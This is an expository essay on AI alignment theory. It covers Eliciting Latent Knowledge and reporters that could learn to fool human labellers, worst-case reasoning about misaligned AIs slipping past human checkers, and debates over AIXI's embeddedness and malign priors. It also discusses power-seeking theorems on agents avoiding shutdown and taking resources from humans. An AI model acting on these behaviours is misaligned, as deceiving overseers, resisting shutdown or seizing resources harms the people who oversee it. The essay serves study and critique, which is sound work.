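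They play the game with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. As in the human-feedback example, an AI predicts what a camera will show and picks the plan whose predicted video people like best. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the AI's model must represent the swap or the tampering in some form. The problem is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to truthfully answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

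The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hoping that it also answers truthfully in harder cases.

For the counterexample, the breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables connected by probabilities. Its variables might record what is at each point in space, while people have a different net, with variables such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which translates the predictor's variables into the human ones, or a *human simulator*, which uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

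| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case, diamond safe | "safe" | "safe" |
| Simple case, obvious theft | "stolen" | "stolen" |
| Theft that would fool people | "stolen" | "safe" |

The training data contains only cases like those in the first two rows, so both reporters get the same score. If people sometimes mislabel the data, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. The breaker hasn't shown that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and that this uncertainty is enough to make them look for a better proposal.

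The reporter's answer must still be unambiguously wrong, and the breaker must argue that the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly. A case where people would disagree about whether someone had tampered with the camera doesn't count.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" admits that no real AI will consist of one large Bayes net, but argues that an AI could plausibly reason this way about some things some of the time. It also reports similar counterexamples for the other simple kinds of predictor tried. It adds that it would be odd for a method to work on realistic predictors and fail on this one, where a truthful reporter's behavior is easy to describe. This is a better argument than plausibility alone, because the counterexample depends only on the training answers coming from people. A messier predictor would not change that, although it might change which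 reporter is easier to learn.

In later rounds the builder gives the data labelers more and more help, and the breaker answers each time with a reporter that simulates better-informed people. The builder eventually tries imitative generalization, and the breaker replies that the net that predicts best may have no variable for the diamond.

### Shlegeris on reasons for assuming the worst

People assume the worst for different reasons, and not all of them justify rejecting a proposal. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished several of these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021).

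One reason to rule out a proposal on a single plausible failure story is that something may be searching for the flaw. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten people check them, the AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even if such actions are rare. A single flaw is then a good reason to reject the checking scheme, unless the AI couldn't find it.

A different reason is that most of the possible outcomes may be bad. Gradient descent doesn't optimize for misalignment, but training may still be more likely to produce a misaligned AI than an aligned one. If half of the policies it might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned AI would be about half. The risk therefore depends on how common misaligned policies are, and a story showing that one exists is little evidence of that. Shlegeris himself confused these two reasons until shortly before he wrote the post.

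In the vault example, gradient descent selects the reporter and is not optimizing for a bad one, so the breaker's counterexample doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a human simulator. But if the reporter is a human simulator, the AI's search for the plan that looks best will favour any plan that fools the reporter. The counterexample is therefore stronger evidence about what happens after training than about what training produces.

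Shlegeris also describes assuming the worst to find a general solution. Cryptographers design their systems as if someone were reading every message, although usually nobody is, because a system that is secure under this assumption is also secure in easier cases. This reason is the closest to Christiano's own. It justifies looking for a better proposal, but it doesn't show that the current one will fail.

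Another reason concerns where to direct effort. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. The same progress on alignment then raises the chance of success about 25 times as much from 50% as from 1% or 99%. People who think things will probably go well should therefore work on situations worse than they expect. This can help someone choose a research topic, but it is not evidence against any proposal.

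Unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris mentions a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data, and thinks there may be a hundred scenarios that are about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one happens. The sensible response is to fix as many as possible and reject the proposal only if too many remain. Ryan Greenblatt also suggested to Shlegeris that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. That is a reason to trust every proposal less, but it doesn't help decide which one to reject.

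Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, proposed separating the question of when to *believe* that things will go badly from the question of when to *focus* on cases where they do. A developer deciding whether to deploy an AI needs to know what to believe, and a failure story counts heavily there if something will be searching for the flaw or if there is evidence that the failure is common. A researcher deciding what to work on next can reject a proposal on much weaker grounds, because a mistake would waste some effort and perhaps leave a good idea neglected.

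### The Alignment Research Center after 2021

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 on solving the vault problem or understanding why it is hard. It has since reorganised its research around a different goal, which is to predict a neural network's behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that they had found the original problem philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing models. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the new goal as more concrete and more directly useful.

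This matters for safety because a model may behave catastrophically only in very rare cases. If it does so on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9% chance of missing it. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the model's internal workings, and then train the model to reduce the estimate.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer explains that such an estimate must never rest on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. His example is estimating how much more often the numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors than an odd one. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 40 more even cases than odd. Ordinary sampling gives an estimated difference of $40/1000$, or 4%. Winer's kind of estimator starts from the presumption that the two cases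 are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. It counts the 40 only for the numbers checked, so its estimate is $40/2^{30}$, practically zero. If the presumption is wrong, someone has to find the structure that makes it wrong and supply it to the estimator.

ARC has an algorithm that outperforms sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use it. He writes that continued failure to do so "will be a huge red flag".

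ARC still uses the worst case to guide its work. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, no analysis of the finished network would work. ARC therefore gave its method access to the training process, so that it can record each structure as it forms, and kept the rest of the plan.

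Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

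He also sees a 20–30% chance that other people's existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He still calls the research great work that many people should continue, and presents ARC as a backup for the cases in which it fails. In Phuong's terms, he is choosing which cases to focus on. He criticises an essay he wrote in 2016 for concentrating too much on new methods, and now thinks that scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work.

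In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. This is compatible with the 20–30% figure, which concerns whether existing methods *can* work, because he also thinks developers may fail to apply them well enough. But if ARC's approach succeeds, he expects it to work even if training reliably produces AIs that behave well only to score well. His 2021 method required proposals to survive this kind of case.

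## The case for demanding proof of informal criticisms of AIXI

Christiano gives up his own proposals because of one plausible story of how they could fail. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, asks much more of AIXI's critics. In a January 2025 essay, he reviewed nearly every common objection to AIXI and concluded that many are roughly right but too informal to show exactly why AIXI fails, or whether it does. He had originally titled the essay as a rebuttal of almost all of them, but withdrew that title as a drastic overstatement.

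He wants proofs because the reasons for a failure may be more useful than the failure itself. Even AIXI's critics usually accept it as an excellent model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with a world it isn't part of. If it breaks down outside that setting, alignment researchers could learn which obstacles they face, and when, from knowing exactly where it does. A proof that agents like AIXI cannot improve themselves would be good news, since it might suggest how to build useful systems that can't improve themselves.

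Wyeth's own replies are often informal too. He expects that a very small change to AIXI will let it cope with being part of the world, and points out that people got by for thousands of years while believing in souls separate from their bodies. Like the criticisms, these replies are not proofs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to be more rigorous in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Wyeth said he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and hadn't found one. They got surprising results in both directions.

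### The anvil problem

Wyeth compares AIXI's interaction with its environment to playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, and nothing on the screen can hurt them.

Suppose someone runs AIXI on a miraculous computer inside a robot. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can contain an exact copy of AIXI, so no hypothesis describes a world in which that computer produces AIXI's choices. Critics at MIRI therefore warned that the robot might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

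AIXI does consider worlds in which an anvil falls, the screen goes black and the reward stays at zero forever, so it is too strong to say, as people often do, that AIXI gives no probability to its own destruction. An anonymous AIXI specialist who answered the MIRI critics saw no real difference between such a world and death. AIXI rules out a narrower possibility, that its *choices* depend on the computer under the anvil.

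The critics also argued that AIXI would give the black screen little weight until it had seen something similar, because its observations had always continued and a program with an extra clause for going black is longer than one without it. The specialist replied that any learner may not know that anvils are dangerous until it has learned about them, and that AIXI's operators could teach it by giving very low rewards whenever it tried something risky.

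Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, just as humans who believed in souls did. A commenter objected that humans also feel pain, and that people born unable to feel it often maim or kill themselves by accident. Wyeth answered that engineers could send AIXI a penalty when its body is at risk, and that it could learn to avoid the penalty long before it understood the cause. Such a penalty might well protect a robot, but it doesn't show whether AIXI could work out the danger for itself.

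Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about that for some time, until they noticed they were using different definitions. The definition of AIXI specifies what AIXI does after any history its own choices could have produced. It doesn't cover *off-policy* histories, in which the robot has done something AIXI did not choose, as happens when the computer is damaged.

Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the computer. AIXI chooses "left", but the magnet changes the signal and the robot's arm moves right. One version of AIXI remembers the action that was actually sent, "right", so it sees no discrepancy to explain. Wyeth likens it to someone who watches a foolish friend play a game and then takes over the controller. The friend's bad moves aren't evidence about the rules. This version never learns that magnets affect its choices, and it may well drop the anvil.

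Another version ignores that record and recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step, given what it had observed. It concludes that it chose "left" and saw the arm go right, so it learns that a magnet near the computer changes the effects of its choices. Once it understands such interference, it can infer that an anvil would interfere permanently.

Wyeth proved a theorem about the recalculating version. Let $\mu$ be the world, let $f$ be a computable rule by which something interferes with the agent's actions, and let $\mu_f$ be a world that has the same interference built into its rules. If $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$, then

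$$V_{\mu}(f \circ \pi_{\text{recalculating}}) = V_{\mu_f}(\pi_{\text{AIXI}})$$

The left side is the recalculating agent's expected reward when something tampers with its actions. The right side is ordinary AIXI's expected reward in a game where the same tampering is part of the rules. The agent therefore handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment.

The theorem does not guarantee that either agent does well. AIXI can fail disastrously in a single world, as HeavenHell shows, and dropping an anvil is the same kind of irreversible choice. Wyeth's argument that the recalculating version would avoid it is informal. He assumes someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI, and engineers first tamper with its computer harmlessly while it watches. He also couldn't establish how such an approximation would regard extra computing power. It might treat its earlier,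 worse choices as interference and seek more computing power to prevent similar ones.

The anvil problem is a sound criticism of the version of AIXI that remembers its actions, but probably not of the other version if its engineers train it carefully. Hutter's definition fits both versions, and the two sides were describing different ones, so no description of the anvil, however vivid, could have settled their dispute.

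### Would AIXI conclude that its actions do nothing?

In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), Christiano argued that a physical version of AIXI would probably come to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and would then behave erratically. He imagines AIXI running on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire carrying observations in and another carrying actions out. The universe outside follows simple physical laws that AIXI can discover. Two models then predict its observations perfectly:

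- In Model 1, AIXI's choices set the voltage on the output wire, and physics determines everything else.
- In Model 2, physics determines everything, including the voltage on the output wire, because the computer in the box is a physical object too.

Model 1 has to specify where and when AIXI's choices enter the physical world. Christiano supposes that this takes 10,000 bits, which he thinks is optimistic. Model 2 doesn't need those bits, so it gets about $2^{10000}$ times as much weight.

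Under Model 2 every action leads to the same reward, so this model can't affect which action AIXI prefers. AIXI still wouldn't necessarily fall back on Model 1 and act normally, because many strange models are longer than Model 2 but far shorter than Model 1. In Christiano's example of such a model, AIXI's choices do nothing unless it outputs a particular 19-digit string, which brings a large reward. AIXI would try the string, get nothing, and move on to a similar model with a different string.

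Wyeth replies that AIXI never has to explain where its actions come from, because Hutter's definition gives them to every hypothesis as input. As long as the robot's movements match its record of what it chose, that record explains them perfectly, and more simply than any physical account. This doesn't fully answer Christiano, because his models also receive the actions as input and need the 10,000 bits to connect those actions to the wire.

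The argument fails for exact AIXI for a different reason. Christiano asks readers to pretend that a physical computer can run exact AIXI. But Model 2 simulates that computer along with everything else, and no program can simulate exact AIXI, so Model 2 is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

The argument may still apply to an approximation of AIXI, which a program can simulate, and Christiano considered this case separately. An approximation can't simulate the whole world that contains it, so it could check only a few of Model 2's predictions about the output wire. It could easily check Model 1's, so it might go on believing Model 1. Christiano thought the argument would probably fail anyway. People believe that brains obey physics without simulating one, and a sensible approximation should be able to reach a similar conclusion about its own computer, especially if it could watch the hardware at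 work. Whether it would do so depends on how it approximates AIXI, which Christiano doesn't specify.

Wyeth's other reply is that the strange models should cancel out, because for every model that rewards a certain string, another of about the same length punishes it. Christiano had already called this cancellation "outlandishly unlikely". If the model that rewards the string is 50 bits longer than Model 2, it has $2^{9950}$ times the weight of Model 1, so even a minute imbalance between it and its opposite would outweigh Model 1. Neither side has proved anything about whether the models cancel closely enough.

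Wyeth accepts that the argument could matter for variants of AIXI that must predict their own actions as well as their observations, such as the joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter analyse. He has built an approximation of one such agent and reports that it seems to work acceptably.

### The malign prior

Christiano's other argument, from 2016, concerns AIXI's prior, which is called the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior. Ray Solomonoff devised the prediction method AIXI relies on. Mark Xu set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

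The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have a lot of weight. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes only a few bytes to describe. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would cover the rules, a starting position from which intelligent life evolves, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals and output the result as a prediction. A more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, Xu estimates that someone using the prior to make an important decision would have a million bytes or more of information available.

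Beings in such a universe might work out that people elsewhere base decisions on this prior. If they controlled the cell the program reads, they could predict those people's observations correctly until the program gained enough weight, and then make a false prediction that benefited them.

One objection is that a program that predicts well and later lies must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program contains no instruction to lie, because it describes a simple universe and the beings who evolve there decide to lie. Others have suggested that beings with opposing aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that if a hundred universes had equal influence, the beings in each could act with 1% probability and still get their fair share on average.

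The blogger nostalgebraist raises a harder problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program can't calculate it. That makes it difficult for them to work out how to influence anyone who uses it.

In his essay, Wyeth found the argument weak. He thought it required AIXI to believe it lived in a simulation, and that adding simulators to the laws of physics would take extra bits without improving any predictions. He also complained that people kept making claims about the universal prior without proving any theorems.

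Three months later he published *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025). Several researchers had discussed the argument with him at a conference, and a new explanation from Sam Eisenstat had persuaded him. A program that simulates our universe still has to specify which part of it the observations come from. The prior doesn't favor a robot's camera over the inside of a star, because it has no built-in expectation that the predictor is a thinking being or runs on a computer. Simulators who want to influence decisions would simulate only decision-makers, so their program doesn't have to specify much of this information.

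The comparison therefore depends on whether the simulators' laws of physics take fewer bits to describe than the simulators save. If the laws took 200 bits and the simulators saved 300, the simulation would start with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the direct explanation. If the simulators saved only 100 bits, the direct explanation would have that advantage instead. Wyeth doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

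Wyeth now thinks the argument that the prior is malign "isn't obviously logically flawed", but he has many reservations. For the argument to work, the simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power, care a great deal about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want the same thing. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time they might have interfered and did not. He guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, and regards the argument as a needlessly complicated illustration of how a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring.

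All this concerns the exact prior, which no robot could use. One commenter prefers a version that limits programs' length and running time, and sees no sign of trouble there. Another answered that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe, which takes vast computation to simulate. It would presumably exclude most universes full of simulators too. But the search might then settle on an efficient program that predicts well and has goals of its own, so a similar failure could arise without simulators.

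A better explanation changed Wyeth's mind, although there is still no proof. He says he could have taken the argument seriously sooner by thinking like a security engineer. The prior makes a mistaken assumption about where predictions come from, which is the kind of flaw attackers look for. Demanding a proof helps establish whether a failure is real, but here it was a poor guide to which criticisms deserved attention.

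### Soares's game

In 2014, Nate Soares had already given AIXI's defenders something much more definite, a complete game with code that anyone can run. He used MIRI's *Botworld* to write it, a simulated grid of cells in which robots move about, carry objects and run programs. Robots can inspect each other's programs and rewrite their own. *Exploring Botworld* recommends the simulation as a way to find minimal examples of where a type of agent runs into trouble.

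The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100 and shields that Rob can't break in time. The player programs Rob and scores the total value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end.

Omega will trade its \$100 for Rob's \$1, but only if Rob has committed itself to the trade. Omega can't simulate Rob, whose program may be gigantic, so it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory. They must contain a fixed pattern that clearly shows Rob will drop its cargo on the next step and do nothing else. After that, they may start any program. This method may lead Omega to turn away honest partners, but it prevents anyone from cheating Omega.

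To win, Rob moves right on the first step, arranges its registers on the second, drops the \$1 on the third, picks up the \$100 on the fourth and goes home on the fifth. Soares supplies a short program that does this. The program has no intelligence, but it proves that a robot can win.

He then supposes that Rob runs AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI that acts on proven estimates. It plays the game repeatedly and keeps its memory, so it has unlimited time to learn the rules. Its reward is the value of the goods in the left cell if Rob ends the game there, and otherwise zero. At each step AIXItl writes a command, such as "move" or "drop", to Rob's output register. It can't write to the registers that hold its own program, so they never show the pattern that Omega requires. No amount of training or computing power changes this, and even exact AIXI would fail if Botworld could run it.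 Rob can keep its \$1 by staying at home, but it will never get the \$100.

The game refutes the claim that AIXItl remains the best agent of its size after someone installs it in a robot. It doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, because the theorem assumes that an agent affects the world only through its output. In Botworld, the contents of Rob's memory also affect the world.

Soares's example doesn't show that a general-purpose agent other than AIXI would win. As one commenter pointed out, the winning program benefits from its programmer knowing the rules. An agent that could overwrite its own program and had to learn the rules by experiment would probably wreck itself before it learned them. Soares says only that, intuitively, an intelligent agent should be able to win.

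Wyeth also doubts that this standard is fair. A human patient would usually fail too if a doctor provided treatment only after seeing some arbitrary pattern on the patient's brain scan. Soares had already answered a similar objection by saying that human limitations are no reason to expect less of an ideal agent.

People are unlikely ever to negotiate with a robot that reads their memory, so Soares added a game in which information leaks in a more ordinary way, through heat. Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes a lot of computing. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperative Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Heavy computing warms Rob up, and a suspicious Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs on every turn, so it is always hot and gets 1. An agent that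 could stop computing for a while would get 2.

Wyeth finds this far-fetched too. He thinks keeping others from reading an agent's program is a problem for cryptography and good security, not for the theory of agents. But the second game weakens his reply, because Omega needs only a thermometer in that game.

### When a repair becomes a replacement

With Rob wired in the usual way, AIXItl can't modify itself and loses the game. The obvious remedy is to let it write to the registers that hold its program, but Soares pointed out that the resulting agent is no longer AIXItl. After AIXItl's first action, Rob runs whatever program it wrote, and nothing ensures that this program still learns about the world or pursues reward. The proofs about AIXItl therefore no longer apply. Soares allowed that someone might train the new agent to win, but it wasn't clear to him how.

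One commenter proposed an arrangement that seems to avoid both problems. A wrapper program passes Rob's current state to AIXItl and treats AIXItl's output as a complete program for Rob to run. Before running it, the wrapper backs up Rob's memory. The wrapper accepts only programs that are certain to finish, gives them no direct access to the backup, and adds a final instruction that restores the backup. AIXItl can then temporarily rewrite almost all of Rob and still be restored unchanged.

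Omega's rules seem to allow this. Omega checks only eight registers, so the others could hold the backup, and the pattern it demands may end by starting any program, including one that restores the backup. The commenter offered only an outline, not a working robot, but the outline is enough to undermine the argument that AIXItl can't win under any training, because that argument depended on how Soares had connected AIXItl to Rob.

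The commenter insisted that this is still AIXItl, not a variant, because AIXItl is simply running on an elaborate virtual machine. Another commenter argued more generally that any robot needs some component that turns AIXItl's output into movements, which Hutter's definition doesn't specify. If that component can't express "move right", the robot will fail however clever its program is. Soares replied that he meant his statement literally. An agent that can change its own code need not obey AIXItl's equations after the first step, and an AIXItl inside a robot lacks its proven optimality whatever component connects it.

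The first half of his reply is right about the direct wiring, but it doesn't apply to the wrapper, which restores AIXItl before each new decision. The second half is right about both. The commenter admitted that the wrapped AIXItl doesn't understand that it might die and has no control over its backup, which Omega could demand that Rob delete.

The AIXItl guarantees that the wrapped agent keeps matter more than whether it should be called AIXItl. A guarantee, like a failure, carries over to another design if that design still has the features that the proof used.

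| Change to the design | Is the rule for choosing actions still in force? | What happens to earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI recalculates its past choices | Yes, and it agrees with the original wherever the original was defined | They still hold when nothing interferes |
| AIXItl chooses whole programs through a wrapper | Yes, with programs as actions | They hold while the wrapper and backup stay intact |
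| AIXItl writes directly to its own program | Only for the first action | They no longer apply |

The first two changes repair a design, and the last one replaces it. A change is a repair if it keeps the design's guarantees, however much code it adds. The wrapper needs a lot of extra machinery but keeps the guarantees, subject to a condition. Writing directly to the program registers loses all of them, even though it changes only one connection. Wyeth hopes for a very small change to AIXI, but to count as a repair, the change must also preserve the results that made AIXI attractive.

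Neither AIXItl's failure in Soares's game nor its theorems are evidence about a new agent that replaces it. A repaired design keeps its theorems, but every criticism that the repair doesn't address still applies. For example, the wrapped AIXItl might do well in the heat game if it could choose a simple program before Omega started measuring, but it would still lose if Omega measured the heat while it was choosing.

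Soares never denied that some version of AIXItl could win his game. He thought that patching AIXItl was a roundabout way to study self-modification, because researchers could start from a model made for the purpose, such as Orseau and Ring's *space-time embedded intelligence*, in which the environment itself runs the agent's program and can alter it. His claim about AIXI was only that building better and better approximations of it would not be enough to produce an ideal agent.

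Wyeth agrees that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, is not a model of an AI that improves itself. But he thinks theories of embedded agents should build on it, partly because so few people have analysed even its simplest variations. He also doubts that the alternative has a general theory to offer. He argues that once designers have to worry about every detail of an agent's code, and not just its behaviour, they are engineering for one particular environment and should not expect much help from abstract principles.

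## The case that theorems about ideal agents show too little

Wyeth wants AIXI's critics to replace informal stories with theorems. Other researchers have already proved theorems to support a broader worry, that capable AI systems will seek power whatever their goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts their mathematics but argues that the theorems give the worry little support.

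The worry started with stories about single goals. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that most goals would give a capable system reasons to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some means are useful for so many goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A story about one goal can't establish a claim about most goals, so researchers looked for a way to reason about all goals at once.

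### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example shows how their method works. An agent has two moves. One shuts it down (outcome A), and the other takes it into a corridor, where it can choose outcome B or outcome C. Each outcome lasts forever, and the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the final outcome matters. Suppose the outcomes carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

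| Reward for A (shutdown) | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | C |

In four of the six cases the agent does best by avoiding shutdown, because the corridor leads to two of the three outcomes and shutdown is the third. None of these rewards is for survival itself.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If A and B exchange rewards, every assignment in which A is best becomes one in which B is best, and no two assignments turn into the same one. So at least as many assignments favour the corridor as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues extend this to any fork where moves $a$ and $a'$ lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and the outcomes after $a$ include a relabelled copy of those after $a'$. For every reward function $R$,

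$$\#\{\phi : a \text{ is optimal and } a' \text{ is not}\} \;\ge\; \#\{\phi : a' \text{ is optimal and } a \text{ is not}\}$$

where $\phi$ runs over all the ways to reassign $R$'s rewards among the states. A companion result covers agents that care less about later rewards, but it needs a closer match between the two sets of options.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later found larger fractions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They raised the guarantee from a half to three quarters for the small environment in the first paper. They also suggested that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million. In the corridor example, if staying on led to $n$ outcomes instead of two, the share would be $n/(n+1)$.

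Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a position as, roughly, how well an agent can do from there on average across many reward functions. If each outcome has an independent, uniformly random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown has power 1/2 and the corridor has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. But optimal agents don't always choose more power. In another of their environments, one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the second move is better with probability 2/3, because the more powerful position is usually a detour.

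These results assume that the agent knows a finite environment perfectly, always sees which state it is in and acts optimally. They also assume that shutdown is a state with no exit. The results depend on how states are defined, too. Suppose a chatbot's state is everything written so far in a conversation of fixed length. Every reply then leads to an equally large tree of possible continuations, so no reply keeps more options open than another, and the theorem predicts no tendency to favor any of them.

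Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But the theorems do refute the general claim that an AI system would avoid shutdown only if someone had given it something like a human survival instinct. The agent in the corridor example has no such instinct.

### Taking resources from other regions

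*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent assigns its resources to regions and acts in each one, and its actions may produce further resources. The agent values each region separately, adds up the values and picks the strategy with the highest total.

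They call a strategy for one region a *cheap lunch* if it returns everything the agent put in and at some point yields more, as solar panels eventually do. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If it can use the proceeds to improve another region, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region it doesn't care about. This is also true of a region it does care about, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in value to the agent between that region's best and worst outcomes.

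Their illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent gets one unit of energy by scrambling a bit that is set to 1, and can use one unit to set a 0 to 1 somewhere else. It scores each region by multiplying the number of 1s there by the region's weight. Suppose the region where people live has weight 1 and another region has weight 2. Scrambling a 1 in the human region lowers that region's score by 1 and provides the energy to raise the other region's score by 2, so the agent keeps going until it runs out of bits to scramble or to improve.

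Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful for answering people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone or to trade with it. In the model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants. Anyone who expects peaceful trade therefore has to explain why the agent would gain less by force, or why it would care about the people involved.

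### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power may help agents with many different goals, that such agents will probably pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently and catastrophically loses control. Only the last claim supports fears of an existential catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

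He calls his first challenge *premise shifting* because the theorems establish something other than that last claim. In the example, four of six assignments lead the agent to B or C, but B might be counting sheep and C watering a garden. The proof doesn't require either outcome to harm anyone. A critic who wants to conclude that the agent is dangerous must separately argue that B or C involves taking control from people.

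The *wise fool problem* is that the agents in these models have great abilities but very simple minds. An agent capable of disempowering humanity could presumably think about the reasons for and against shutting down, whereas the agent in the example has only three numbers. This challenge is weaker than it first appears, because a single number can summarise a great deal of thought. The model's real omission is how the agent came to have those numbers.

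That gap is the subject of *designer neutrality*. The count gives all six assignments equal weight, but a designer doesn't pick one at random. If she deliberately gives A a reward of 3, the agent shuts down because it maximises the rewards it has, even though four other assignments would have kept it running. The count supports a prediction only if we assume that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other assignments. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

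The bit universe is open to the same objection, since its designers could give the human region a weight of 3. The agent would then move resources into that region. But it would use them to fill the region with 1s, and the people there may want something else. A high weight protects them only if the agent also values the right things about their region, which is harder for a designer to arrange than the weight.

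For *threat durability*, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has three states, the example has five possible outcomes, and the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 3/5 of all assignments. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would now go there. If they really would, designers have an easy fix. If they would instead treat the three states as one because they are practically the same, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. Counting states can also inflate the share of assignments that favour staying on, which rises from 2/3 to 11/12 when B is split into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the walls.

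The last challenge, *amorality*, is that the modelled agents have no moral understanding. If B and C would both be terrible for people and the agent's rewards reflect this, the agent prefers A. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these actions would put a cruel one first, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to be cruel, and neither would adding more cruel options.

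*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) adds that language models already show a good deal of moral understanding. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. An answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a system will do when it acts on its own, which is why researchers also run shutdown tests. Thorstad also discusses cases where training went wrong, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but came to value collecting keys. He replies that these systems were very simple and that broader training should make such mistakes less common. His reply is plausible, but it is a claim about training that the theorems neither support nor contradict.

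Designer neutrality is the most damaging of the five challenges, and the last two largely depend on it. Dreamland and the old lady both show that the number of alternatives doesn't determine how likely an agent is to prefer one of them.

### What agents with random goals have in common

Even if goals were random, they might favour only a few kinds of behaviour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes that an agent's basic desires are randomly selected and asks which choices become more likely as a result. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires and having more choices later, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

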